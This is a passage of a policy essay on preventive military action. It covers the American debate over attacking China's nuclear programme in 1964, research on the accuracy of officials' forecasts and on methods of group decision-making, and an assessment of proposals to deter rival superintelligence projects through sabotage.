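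Until then no civilian official had studied in detail whether an attack was a good idea. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on McGhee's old staff, did so in two studies. In the first, from October 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. China could not reach the United States, while American forces could destroy China, so Chinese leaders would use the bomb only if their territory came under serious attack. He expected the main harm to be political and thought the United States could limit it by reassuring its allies. Kennedy probably never saw the study.

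Johnson's second study, in April 1964, examined the attack itself. He accepted that destroying the sites would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But an attack would gain only four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Critics abroad would accuse the United States of racism for singling out China and of risking a war. He thought world opinion might accept force against a country that openly broke a worldwide arms agreement, but no such agreement existed, and China would probably have tested a bomb before one was reached.

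The planners had also misunderstood their target. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. Johnson thought a sabotage team might be able to destroy Baotou. He judged the uranium plant at Lanzhou "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", though it had been producing bomb-grade uranium since January. A raid on Baotou alone would have left China's source of bomb material intact, so r would have been far smaller than officials in Washington supposed.

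On 15 September 1964 President Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China test its bomb rather than attack without provocation. It is unclear how much the studies influenced him, although Rusk had sent him a summary. He was also campaigning for the November election against an opponent he was attacking as a warmonger, and he wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, and the ambassador replied that Chinese nuclear weapons did not matter to either superpower.

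### What the Chinese bomb led to

In August 1964 the intelligence agencies predicted that China would not test a bomb that year. Allen Whiting, a State Department expert on China, disagreed, partly because agents had reported that the Chinese premier told Mali's leader to expect a test in October. On 15 October the CIA said instead that a test could come at any time and would happen within six to eight months. China tested a uranium bomb the next day.

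The reaction abroad to China's bomb was calmer than Kennedy had feared. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and some Asians took pride in the achievement. Chiang was shocked and demanded an attack on the nuclear sites, but the Americans declined. Burr and Richelson conclude that the officials who expected a cautious China were far more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy, and that an attack would "undoubtedly" have done far more harm than good. That is probably right, but "undoubtedly" is too strong because no attack took place. China did use force later, clashing with the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and invading Vietnam in 1979. Robert Johnson had forecast only that the bomb would not make China reckless.

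The 1969 clashes also revived the idea of attacking China's nuclear sites. That August the Soviet Union threatened to attack them, five years after refusing to discuss a joint attack with the United States. A government that proposes such an attack to a rival cannot easily object when the rival considers one. But Burr and Richelson do not say that Soviet leaders took the idea from the Americans, and those leaders had enough reasons of their own.

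Judged by the four questions, American analysts predicted China's behaviour well, but they were wrong about the date of its first nuclear test and the material used in the bomb. President Kennedy never learned of their best forecast. President Johnson acted as if he believed it, and he had a statement reassuring American allies ready before the test.

### Predictions of a chain reaction

Officials were most worried that other states would follow China. Kennedy warned as a presidential candidate in 1960 that there might be ten, fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1964, but there were five at the end of that year. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) argues that American officials and experts have exaggerated such dangers since 1945. By 1947 many thought a nuclear world war was almost inevitable. Later they expected dozens of irresponsible states, and then terrorists, to get the bomb. Gavin regards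 Mao's China as far more of a "rogue" than Iraq, Iran or North Korea. It had fought American troops in Korea, attacked India and talked casually of winning a nuclear war, yet it built few weapons and soon became a de facto ally of the United States.

Officials who warned of a nuclear "chain reaction" rarely estimated how many other states each new nuclear state would lead to build the bomb. If that number averages m, and m is below 1, one new nuclear state eventually results in an average of 1/(1 − m) new nuclear states, counting itself. The total is 1.25 when m is 0.2, 2 when m is 0.5, and 10 when m is 0.9. When m reaches 1, the spread continues until no capable state is left. Predictions of a "tipping point" assume that m is close to 1.

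Gavin counts eight states that have built the bomb since the United States did, and thinks most countries that wanted one were pursuing regional security or prestige. That suggests a low m, but not zero. India lost a border war to China in 1962 and tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan, India's rival, followed in 1998. So the officials who feared a chain reaction in Asia were partly right, though Japan did not build a bomb and the weapons spread more slowly than they feared.

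Gavin himself raises a good objection to his argument, that nuclear weapons may have spread slowly because officials were alarmed enough to prevent it. After China's nuclear test, President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary. It considered everything from attacking China to living with many nuclear states, and recommended every measure short of preventive action. Its work helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States also pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to give up pursuing the bomb. A forecast that dozens of states would arm if nobody intervened may have been correct, and nobody can test it now. But the same history weakens the case for attacking China, because the spread slowed without an attack.

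Gavin also suggests a reason for the exaggeration. Another state's nuclear weapons, even a weak state's, limit what the United States can do, and he believes this concerned American leaders more than the risk of nuclear war. If so, an adviser who hears that a rival's bomb would be "intolerable" should ask whether the harm would be the destruction of a city or the loss of freedom to intervene.

Mueller (2010) goes further in *Article Review 1*, a review of an earlier article by Gavin. He agrees that fears of tipping points have gone unfulfilled for decades, but thinks Gavin still takes the dangers of the Cold War too seriously. In his view, no one was planning aggression on Hitler's scale, so nuclear weapons had almost nothing to deter. Gavin's chapter gives reasons to doubt this. Declassified records show that some crises were more dangerous than people knew, and Saddam Hussein's captured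 recordings show that he wanted a bomb for coercion as well as deterrence.

### Errors in both directions

Leaders can therefore misjudge the danger of waiting, the side effects of acting, or both. Before the 2003 war the American government overestimated Iraq's weapons and underestimated the violence that would follow. These errors add up because both make an attack look better than it is. If a leader in the running example puts the chance of disaster at 10% and S at 15, he expects an attack to bring a net gain of 5. If the true figures are 5% and 30, the attack brings a net loss of 25. A reluctant leader can make the opposite errors and pass up a worthwhile attack.

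The table sorts the main cases by whether they were well judged. An attack counts if other people reacted roughly as the attacker expected, and a decision to hold back counts if the danger turned out to be about as tolerable as the government thought. Cases marked "disputed" could reasonably go in the other column.

| | Judged well | Judged badly |
|---|---|---|
| Acted | Six-Day War, 1967: Israel removed the immediate threat | Germany, 1914: Britain joined the war, and the quick victory never came |
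| Acted | Syria, 2007: Assad did not retaliate | Japan, 1941: the United States fought on instead of making peace |
| Acted | Iran, June 2025 (disputed): Iran left the Strait of Hormuz open, but war returned in 2026 | Sinai, 1956: an embittered Egypt helped bring on the 1967 war |
| Acted | | Bay of Pigs, 1961: Castro won, and Soviet missiles followed |
| Acted | | Osirak, 1981 (disputed): Iraq expanded its programme in secret |
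| Acted | | Iraq, 2003: insurgency and civil war |
| Acted | | Libya, 2011: militias fought over the country |
| Acted | | Sabotage in Iran, 2020–21: Iran enriched uranium further |
| Acted | | Iran, 2026: the government survived and closed the strait |
| Held back | France, 1875: the war of revenge that Moltke expected did not come | Rhineland, 1936: world war three years later |
| Held back | Soviet Union, 1945–50 (disputed): no nuclear war, but a near miss over Cuba | Czechoslovakia, 1938: Britain and France fought a stronger Germany in 1939 |
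| Held back | Cuba, 1962: the missiles left without an air strike | Israel, October 1973: its enemies fought better than it expected |
| Held back | China, 1964: the bomb did not make China reckless | |
| Held back | South Africa, 1970s: it built a few bombs and later scrapped them | |
| Held back | Pakistan, 1980s (disputed): it has the bomb but has not used it | |
| Held back | North Korea, 1994 (disputed): no war, but a bomb test in 2006 | |

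Nine of the twelve attacks fall in the "judged badly" column, compared with three of the ten decisions to hold back. This does not establish that restraint is usually right, because the gap depends partly on how disputed cases are classified. If every disputed case changed columns, nine of the twelve attacks would still count as badly judged, but so would six of the ten decisions to hold back, and the gap would shrink from 45 percentage points to 15. A single nuclear attack by North Korea or Pakistan would also move a case into the "judged badly" column, because a decision to hold back can still prove wrong for as long as the danger lasts.

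Counting cases also ignores how much harm each one did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the nine bad attacks did 20 units of harm, while two of the bad decisions to hold back did almost none and the third did 1,000. The average harm would then be 15 units for the twelve attacks and 100 for the ten decisions to hold back. Anyone who thinks an attack in 1936 would have prevented the Second World War can accept every placement in the table and still believe governments have attacked too rarely.

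The table also leaves out most of the occasions when a government might have attacked. In *Strategies of Prevention*, Walker (2008) studied how Britain, Russia and the United States responded to rising rivals, mostly over a period of nearly two centuries, and found that they usually preferred measures short of war. The table omits most of those rivalries and many of the plans that leaders dropped.

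The 22 cases are also not independent. Israel or the United States made the decision in 16 of them, and some decisions influenced later ones. For example, Iran's restraint in June 2025 misled American officials in 2026. The cases range from a raid on one building to a world war, and some predate nuclear weapons. An adviser can use the table to find the few cases that resemble the current one, but it is not a sound basis for estimating the probability of success.

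## How accurate officials' forecasts are and what improves them

Past cases cannot supply the odds, so most of the numbers in the decision rule have to come from judgement. Psychologists and political scientists have tested the judgement of officials and experts on other questions by checking thousands of their forecasts against what happened.

### Measuring accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, so two failures in ten such forecasts are consistent with perfect calibration. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster also discriminates, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to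 those that don't.

The Brier score measures both skills together. It is the average squared difference between the forecaster's stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an event counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

An official who is 90% sure of each of ten statements, six of which are true, gets a Brier score of (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.33, where lower is better. If she had said 60% each time, she would have scored 0.24. Although most of the statements she believed were true, her overconfidence made her score worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% each time.

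### Experts, volunteers, analysts and officials

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of political forecasting over almost twenty years. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the experts were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models.

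In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the common claim that this result proves experts do no better than chance, though they confirm that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity and held no competition, so they had little reason to try hard.

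In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence community began a competition in which five teams forecast things like oil prices and naval clashes between China and Japan. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions that could reasonably be given a probability between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers. Its best method of combining their forecasts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 86% of daily forecasts. The top 2% of volunteers, called superforecasters, kept their lead from one year to the next, which is good evidence that they were not just lucky.

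Some professional analysts are also very accurate. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that fifteen Canadian government analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability in their internal drafts, though not in the finished reports. They put 94% of the forecasts on the right side of 50%. Their main fault was underconfidence. When they gave an event a 75% chance, they should have given it about 90%. They were most cautious on the hardest and most important questions. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" and reported the same pattern.

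Officials who answer quickly do much worse. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries, who were studying at four defence institutions in NATO countries. They made 63,130 judgements, mostly about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 58% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 96% of them would have done better by being less sure of every answer. They were even more overconfident about future events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, though those questions may have been harder.

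The Canadian analysts wrote about subjects they knew, consulted colleagues and had to defend their drafts to a manager, while Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions on many subjects in one sitting. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, suspect that many of the Canadian questions were also easy, because more than half the forecasts earned almost perfect scores. The follow-up found no support for that explanation, but only asking both groups the same questions could settle it.

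In a decision to attack, analysts write careful estimates for leaders who have already formed quick convictions. If both patterns hold, an analyst's "probably" may deserve more weight than the word suggests, and a leader's "certainly" deserves much less. When officials think an outcome is likely, Friedman advises them to treat the chance as closer to 60% than 90%. That advice would have made the Canadian analysts' good forecasts worse, so an adviser needs to know a forecaster's record before correcting the forecast.

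### What carries over to preventive action

Mandel and Barnes's study excluded about 580 judgements of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". A forecast of how a country will respond to an attack has this form. Nobody can score it if the government decides not to attack. If the government does attack, its own choices help decide the response, as Israel's silence did after it bombed the Syrian reactor. By contrast, forecasters in a tournament have no influence over outcomes such as the price of oil.

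Most of the tested forecasts also covered short periods. Tetlock and Mellers note that 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, while many second-order effects take years to appear. Tetlock ran a small test of longer forecasts, asking 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

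When Tetlock and colleagues checked the forecasts in 2022, specialists in nuclear weapons had done clearly better than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in secession and border disputes had done no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092). Overall, the forecasters had overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated how often borders would change. In the decision rule, the first error would raise p and the second would lower S, so both would make an attack look better than it is. However, the samples were tiny, border changes are only a rough stand-in for destabilisation, and the underestimate of them was statistically significant only for the five-year forecasts.

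Forecasters also tend to underestimate how fast a small risk adds up over time. If an event has probability f each year, independent of other years, the probability that it happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. For example, a 3% yearly chance that a bombed country's grievance leads to war becomes a 46% chance over twenty years.

A good Brier score is weak evidence that an analyst can forecast rare catastrophes, because it treats a missed war like any other error of the same size. If the true chance that an attack starts a nuclear war is 2% and an analyst puts it at zero, the mistake worsens her average score on such forecasts by only 0.02², or 0.0004. In the running example, however, a 2% chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 1,000 units is enough to reach the limit of 20 on S. Tetlock and Mellers remark that nobody will praise an analyst whose only error was to miss World War III.

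### Anticipating an opponent's reply

Experienced leaders think further ahead than students, but rarely very far. *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law* describes a game that Hafner-Burton and her colleagues played with more than 100 American policy and business leaders, including members of Congress and trade negotiators. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. A player who expects the others to work that out picks 22, and a further step leads to 15. Most leaders thought one or two steps ahead, and very few went further.

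A number game is much simpler than a crisis, and steps of reasoning are not the same as moves in a war. Still, the result is a reason to write out the possible moves and responses rather than trust a leader to imagine them. A leader who thinks only about the opponent's first move will miss the harm his own side's response can add.

Leaders may also refuse offers they would benefit from accepting. UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All* reports that policymakers in a bargaining experiment rejected low offers more often than the general public did, against their own interest. They seemed to expect the same of each other, since they made fairer offers to fellow policymakers. An ultimatum may therefore fail even when yielding is the target's best option.

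The usual advice for predicting an opponent's decisions is to imagine being in its position. *Role Thinking* reports a test of this on nine real conflicts, in which participants considered each side's view and then forecast what the sides had decided. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and organisational behaviour students 33%, compared with 28% expected from guessing.

*Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells 2024) suggests why effort may not be enough. Half of its 839 American participants described why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and the other half guessed what such people would say. Guessers who shared the worry did better than chance, but those who did not share it did no better than chance. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not help. An official who is sure that his own country threatens nobody may have the same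 difficulty imagining why an enemy fears it.

Taking the other side's view does not reliably reduce escalation. Landau-Wells cites an experiment by Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek with American and Chinese participants, in which taking the adversary's view led some people to escalate and others to hold back, depending on what they already believed about the adversary. Someone who thinks an opponent is hostile may imagine its hostility more vividly. Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise* warns that imagining another person's view might reduce accuracy when one knows too little about that person's life. In 1962 Kennedy did not rely on imagination alone, and consulted Llewellyn Thompson, who had dealt with Khrushchev in person.

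### Plans that depend on several assumptions

If a plan depends on four independent assumptions, and each is 80% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8^4, or 41%. A leader who hears that each assumption is very likely to hold can easily approve a plan that will probably fail.

In April 1961, the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Castro. The plan assumed that air strikes would destroy Castro's small air force, that the exiles would hold a beachhead, that other Cubans would rise up in support, and that President Kennedy would be able to deny U.S. involvement, as he wanted. All four assumptions proved wrong, and Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days.

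Overconfidence makes the problem much worse. Four independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have a 66% chance of all being right. If statements judged 90% likely are true only 58% of the time, as in Friedman's survey, the chance falls to 11%.

Assumptions are often not independent. In the first example, the chance that all four hold stays at 80% if the same cause decides them all, but could be as low as 20% if they tend to fail separately. Shared causes therefore help a plan that needs every assumption to hold, but hurt one whose assumptions are meant to back each other up, like the four American beliefs about the Strait of Hormuz.

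Removing an assumption from a plan often helps more than making that assumption more likely to hold. If a plan depends on four assumptions, each 80% likely to hold, raising one to 90% lifts the plan's chance of success from 41% to 46%, while removing it lifts the chance to 51%. A warning that describes a disaster in four steps, each 80% likely, likewise has a 41% chance of coming true, even if the detail makes it sound more likely. But the disaster itself is usually more likely than any one story of it, because it can happen in many ways, while a plan may have only one way to succeed.

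### Putting numbers on forecasts and scoring them

Even a little feedback can reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, Friedman gave a random group of officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident. They spent about two minutes reading it. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, which was better than the 0.291 of officials who did not see the text but still worse than answering 50% to everything. Because the survey followed immediately, it is unknown how long the benefit lasts.

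In the Good Judgment Project, training against common errors improved accuracy by about 10%, and having people work in teams or bet against each other in prediction markets added roughly another 10%. Better statistical methods of combining the forecasts improved accuracy by a further 35% over a simple average. The most useful step was to move the average further from 50%. If five people with different evidence each say 70%, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, so the right figure is above 70%. The same adjustment would make a single overconfident official's forecast less accurate.

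Officials' estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In one experiment, Friedman asked half of the participants how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and asked the other half how likely it was that Islamic State had killed more. The two answers should have added up to 100%, but across 280 such questions the average total was 110%. Officials found it easier to believe whichever statement they were asked about. Before a strike, analysts should therefore list all the likely responses and divide 100% among them, rather than estimate the chance of retaliation on its own.

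Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so do not know what biases they have. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the American agencies resist measurement and prefer to review analyses critically. Managers can use such reviews to catch weak reasoning, but not to learn whether events their office calls "likely" happen 60% or 90% of the time.

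For preventive action, analysts could score forecasts of smaller events that happen more often. In the months before a possible strike, they could estimate the chance that the target government will move its missiles, let in an inspector or recall an ambassador within thirty days. Accurate forecasts would be some evidence that the analysts understand that government, although they could not confirm the analysts' estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

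### War games

People predict the outcome of a conflict much better when they act it out than when they only think about it. *Role Thinking* reports that groups of students who played the parties and dealt with one another reached the actual decision 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for people who only imagined the roles in the same nine conflicts. This is probably partly because players have to respond to moves that someone else thought of. Most of the nine conflicts were not military, though.

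Governments have sometimes ignored accurate war games. *Role Playing* (2020) recounts how senior American officers acted out a bombing campaign against North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would not achieve its aims, and that unlimited bombing had some military advantages but was worse overall than no bombing. President Johnson and his advisers chose limited bombing, and it failed. Decades of games about Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz had as little effect on the decision to attack Iran in 2026.

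The organisers can also distort a game. In Millennium Challenge, a very large American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded an imaginary enemy in the Persian Gulf. He used missiles and swarms of small boats to sink much of the simulated American fleet. The organisers refloated the ships and limited what he could do because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise other tasks, but in doing so they overrode the most useful result of the exercise. Van Riper gave up command in protest.

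A single war game shows only one way events might unfold, and its players have nothing to lose if they guess wrong. Advisers should run several games with different players and treat the results as a list of possible responses for analysts to assign probabilities to. If the opponent closes a strait in three games out of five, advisers have a strong reason to ask how the navy would reopen it. They should not read the result as a 60% chance of closure, because the players may share the same mistaken beliefs.

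### Dissenters, imagined failures and structured debate

Groups can correct their members' errors or make them worse. In a large experiment on judging an adversary's resolve, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups started with higher estimates than individuals and revised them less after new information. If advisers behave the same way, a warning that reaches them after their first discussion will have less effect than an earlier one. One remedy is to have each adviser write down a forecast before the first meeting.

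Another remedy is to appoint someone to argue against the plan, though sincere dissent may work better. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups with a member who really disagreed thought more originally than groups with a role-playing devil's advocate. People can dismiss an appointed critic as just doing a job. During the debates over Vietnam in 1964 and 1965, Under Secretary of State George Ball sincerely opposed sending more forces, but President Johnson's circle came to treat him as its resident devil's advocate. His presence may have reassured them that they had heard the other side. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence created a unit to challenge its own assessments, but the unit did not prevent another surprise in October 2023.

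The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a different exercise, called a premortem. The leader tells the advisers to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed badly, and each of them writes down why. This makes raising doubts part of the task, so nobody seems disloyal for having them. In an experiment by Klein's team, students who did this with a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in the plan than students who listed its advantages and drawbacks. Lower confidence would have been an improvement for most of Friedman's officials, though it is not the same as better judgement. Advisers should also imagine that the government waited and the disaster came, because otherwise the exercise will bias them against acting.

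In a structured debate, two groups defend opposing plans or sets of assumptions before anyone decides. David Schweiger and his colleagues tested this method with business students in the 1980s. Groups that debated, or that had a devil's advocate, made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and less willing to keep working together. A leader who values a harmonious team may therefore abandon these methods even though they led to better recommendations.

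### Kennedy's advisers in 1961 and 1962

The CIA officials who designed the Bay of Pigs landing also told Kennedy how likely it was to succeed. To keep the plan secret, they excluded the CIA's own intelligence analysts and the State Department's Cuba experts, who were best placed to judge whether Cubans would rebel. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, opposed the plan in memos but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for not saying more. After Senator William Fulbright spoke against the landing in April, Kennedy asked the others at the table for their opinions, and most supported it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had given him only an ambiguous written assessment of its chances.

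Kennedy had also weakened the plan without realising it. He wanted a quieter landing, so the CIA moved it from the town of Trinidad to the more remote Bay of Pigs. The exiles were supposed to escape to the Escambray mountains if the landing failed, but those mountains were now about eighty miles away, beyond a large swamp. If his advisers had written down the plan's assumptions, they would have had a better chance of noticing that the move made one of them false.

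In October 1962 Kennedy organised his advisers differently. He stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. The advisers split into groups that wrote out the cases for an air strike and for a blockade, including what to do if things went wrong, then exchanged papers and criticised each other's. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, junior officials argued with their superiors as equals. On the first day the president expected to bomb at least the missile sites, but by the end of the week he had chosen the blockade, so the discussions probably changed his mind.

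The psychologist Irving Janis made Kennedy's decisions on the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Cuban missile crisis famous as examples of groupthink and its avoidance. Groupthink is his term for the way close-knit groups suppress doubts to preserve agreement. The comparison is useful because many of the same people took part in both decisions. But Janis chose the cases knowing how they had ended, and Kennedy had changed between them. After the Bay of Pigs he distrusted confident assurances from the CIA and the military, so he might have chosen carefully in the missile crisis under almost any procedure. Even with the better procedure, Kennedy and his advisers did not learn that Soviet battlefield nuclear warheads were in Cuba.

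### Matching the remedy to the failure

Drastic action can go wrong because nobody foresaw an effect, as with those warheads, or because the leader discounted a sound warning, as Johnson did about bombing North Vietnam. More analysis may help with the first failure but does little about the second, because the leader already had the analysis.

| Remedy | If nobody foresaw the effect | If the leader discounted the warning |
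|---|---|---|
| Numerical forecasts, scored later | Little help, because nobody scores a question that no one asked | Useful: the leader can see how far he differs from the analysts, and how often they have been right |
| War games | Best, because opposing players think of moves that the planners did not | Weak if the leader only reads a summary; probably stronger if he or his deputies play |
| Appointed dissenter | Some help, if the dissenter has access to the evidence | Weak, because the leader can dismiss the objections as part of the job |
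| Premortem | Good for doubts that advisers have kept to themselves | Some help, if the leader takes part |
| Structured debate | Some help, because critics question the other side's assumptions | Best, if the leader hears the debate before he has chosen |

The ratings in the table are judgements, since the experiments mostly involved students or people with no power to start a war. No experiment tested whether a head of government who had already decided would listen.

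An adviser can check which failure is likely by asking the leader to write his own probability for each main effect next to the analysts' figures. If the analysts say 60% and the leader says 10%, he has discounted the warning, and the adviser should find out why. He may have a good reason, such as a private assurance from the other side. If the figures agree, he believes the warning, and the disagreement is about something else. He may think he can handle the effect, as Trump apparently did with the Strait of Hormuz, in which case the adviser should ask for an estimate of how long that would take. Or he may think the danger he wants to prevent is so great that he would accept the effect anyway. Better forecasts of side effects won't settle that disagreement, because it is about values or the size of the danger.

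## Judging proposals to stop a rival's advanced AI by force

No government is publicly known to have attacked another country's AI project to stop it from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Some writers on AI strategy expect governments to do so if a rival gets close, and a few think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Advisers judging these claims have no known precedent to study and no forecasters with a record on the question. Older cases of preventive action still help, because the argument for disabling a data centre depends on the same estimates as the argument for bombing a reactor.

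### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known version of the argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI companies. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could destroy the other without being destroyed itself.

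Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it is complete. Since every state can foresee this, they expect none to make the attempt. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position, though keeping it stable would take work.

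Hendrycks and colleagues list the ways a rival could disable an AI project in order of escalation. After spying on the project, the rival could sabotage it covertly, for instance by having an insider corrupt the training data or hackers spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model. It could then openly attack the data centre's cooling systems or power plant, and after that fire missiles at the data centre itself. The last step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

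Threatening to sabotage advanced AI projects can work only if five conditions hold. Rivals must see the project as a threat to their survival and find out about it in time. Sabotage must succeed, with consequences the attacker can bear. And the threat must restrain governments that would otherwise race. If an adviser gave each condition an 80% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%.

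### Whether rivals would feel threatened, and in time

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about weapons that superintelligence might make possible, such as a way to track every nuclear submarine or an impenetrable missile defence. A country facing either would lose the protection of its nuclear weapons. They cite Bertrand Russell's proposals for the Soviet Union and the American debate about China's bomb as evidence that governments contemplate drastic action in such situations. Neither led to an attack, so these precedents support the claim that governments consider preventive action against a rising rival, but not the stronger claim that "states will not sit by quietly".

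The political scientist James Fearon argues, in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his argument but adds that a groundless fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

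Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks no single moment will give one country absolute power. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he predicts that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields. He expects many of its advantages to take years to have practical effects, because people will still have to test the discoveries and build the products. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most reports suggest Chinese experts also expect a gradual contest. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and they see no clear public sign that China is racing to build it.

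These are good reasons to think that neither government feels threatened enough today, but weaker reasons to think that neither ever will. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

A government would also have to recognize in time when a rival's AI project called for an attack. Mazarr argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one possible threshold, a project in which AI systems take over AI research and improve one another, but this too can begin gradually. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already have arrived, given how much engineering AI coding agents now do. If so, the leading countries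 have begun to cross that threshold without being attacked, and an adviser would have to say how much further progress would justify an attack.

Spying on AI companies may be easy. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most of them. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a list of arguments and counterpoints by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise doubts that American security can stop China from tracking technical progress. It concludes that Chinese beliefs about the danger will probably stay close to the truth. Its counterpoint is that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that the current kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, Chinese leaders could have excellent intelligence about an American project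 and still not see it as dangerous.

Stolen messages also cannot show for certain what a half-finished model will be able to do. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and that current tests are often inaccurate. In 1964, American analysts had photographs of China's nuclear plants and still misidentified the bomb's material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a rival's large projects are dangerous, and that spies flag 80% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. Of every 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 dangerous and 95 harmless ones, so about 70% of the flagged projects would be harmless.

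### Damage, delay and retaliation

Mazarr's most concrete objection is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that an attacker needs only to disrupt the one project that alarms it, not destroy a country's whole AI industry, and that large projects are fragile. Training runs often go wrong for reasons nobody understands, which makes sabotage easier to hide. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, could push costs to several hundred billion dollars, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

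That answer is strong for a single attack on a single site, but it leaves open how much time the attack gains. After losing a training run, the target still has its researchers, its methods, most of its chips and probably copies of earlier models. Iran could rebuild centrifuge plants within a year or two, and an AI company with spare computers might need only months. By the formula used for weapons programmes, a six-month delay removes about 2.5% of the risk if h, the yearly chance that something ends the danger, is 5%. If the attack also makes the target 10% more likely to press on, r becomes −7%, meaning the attack has increased the risk.

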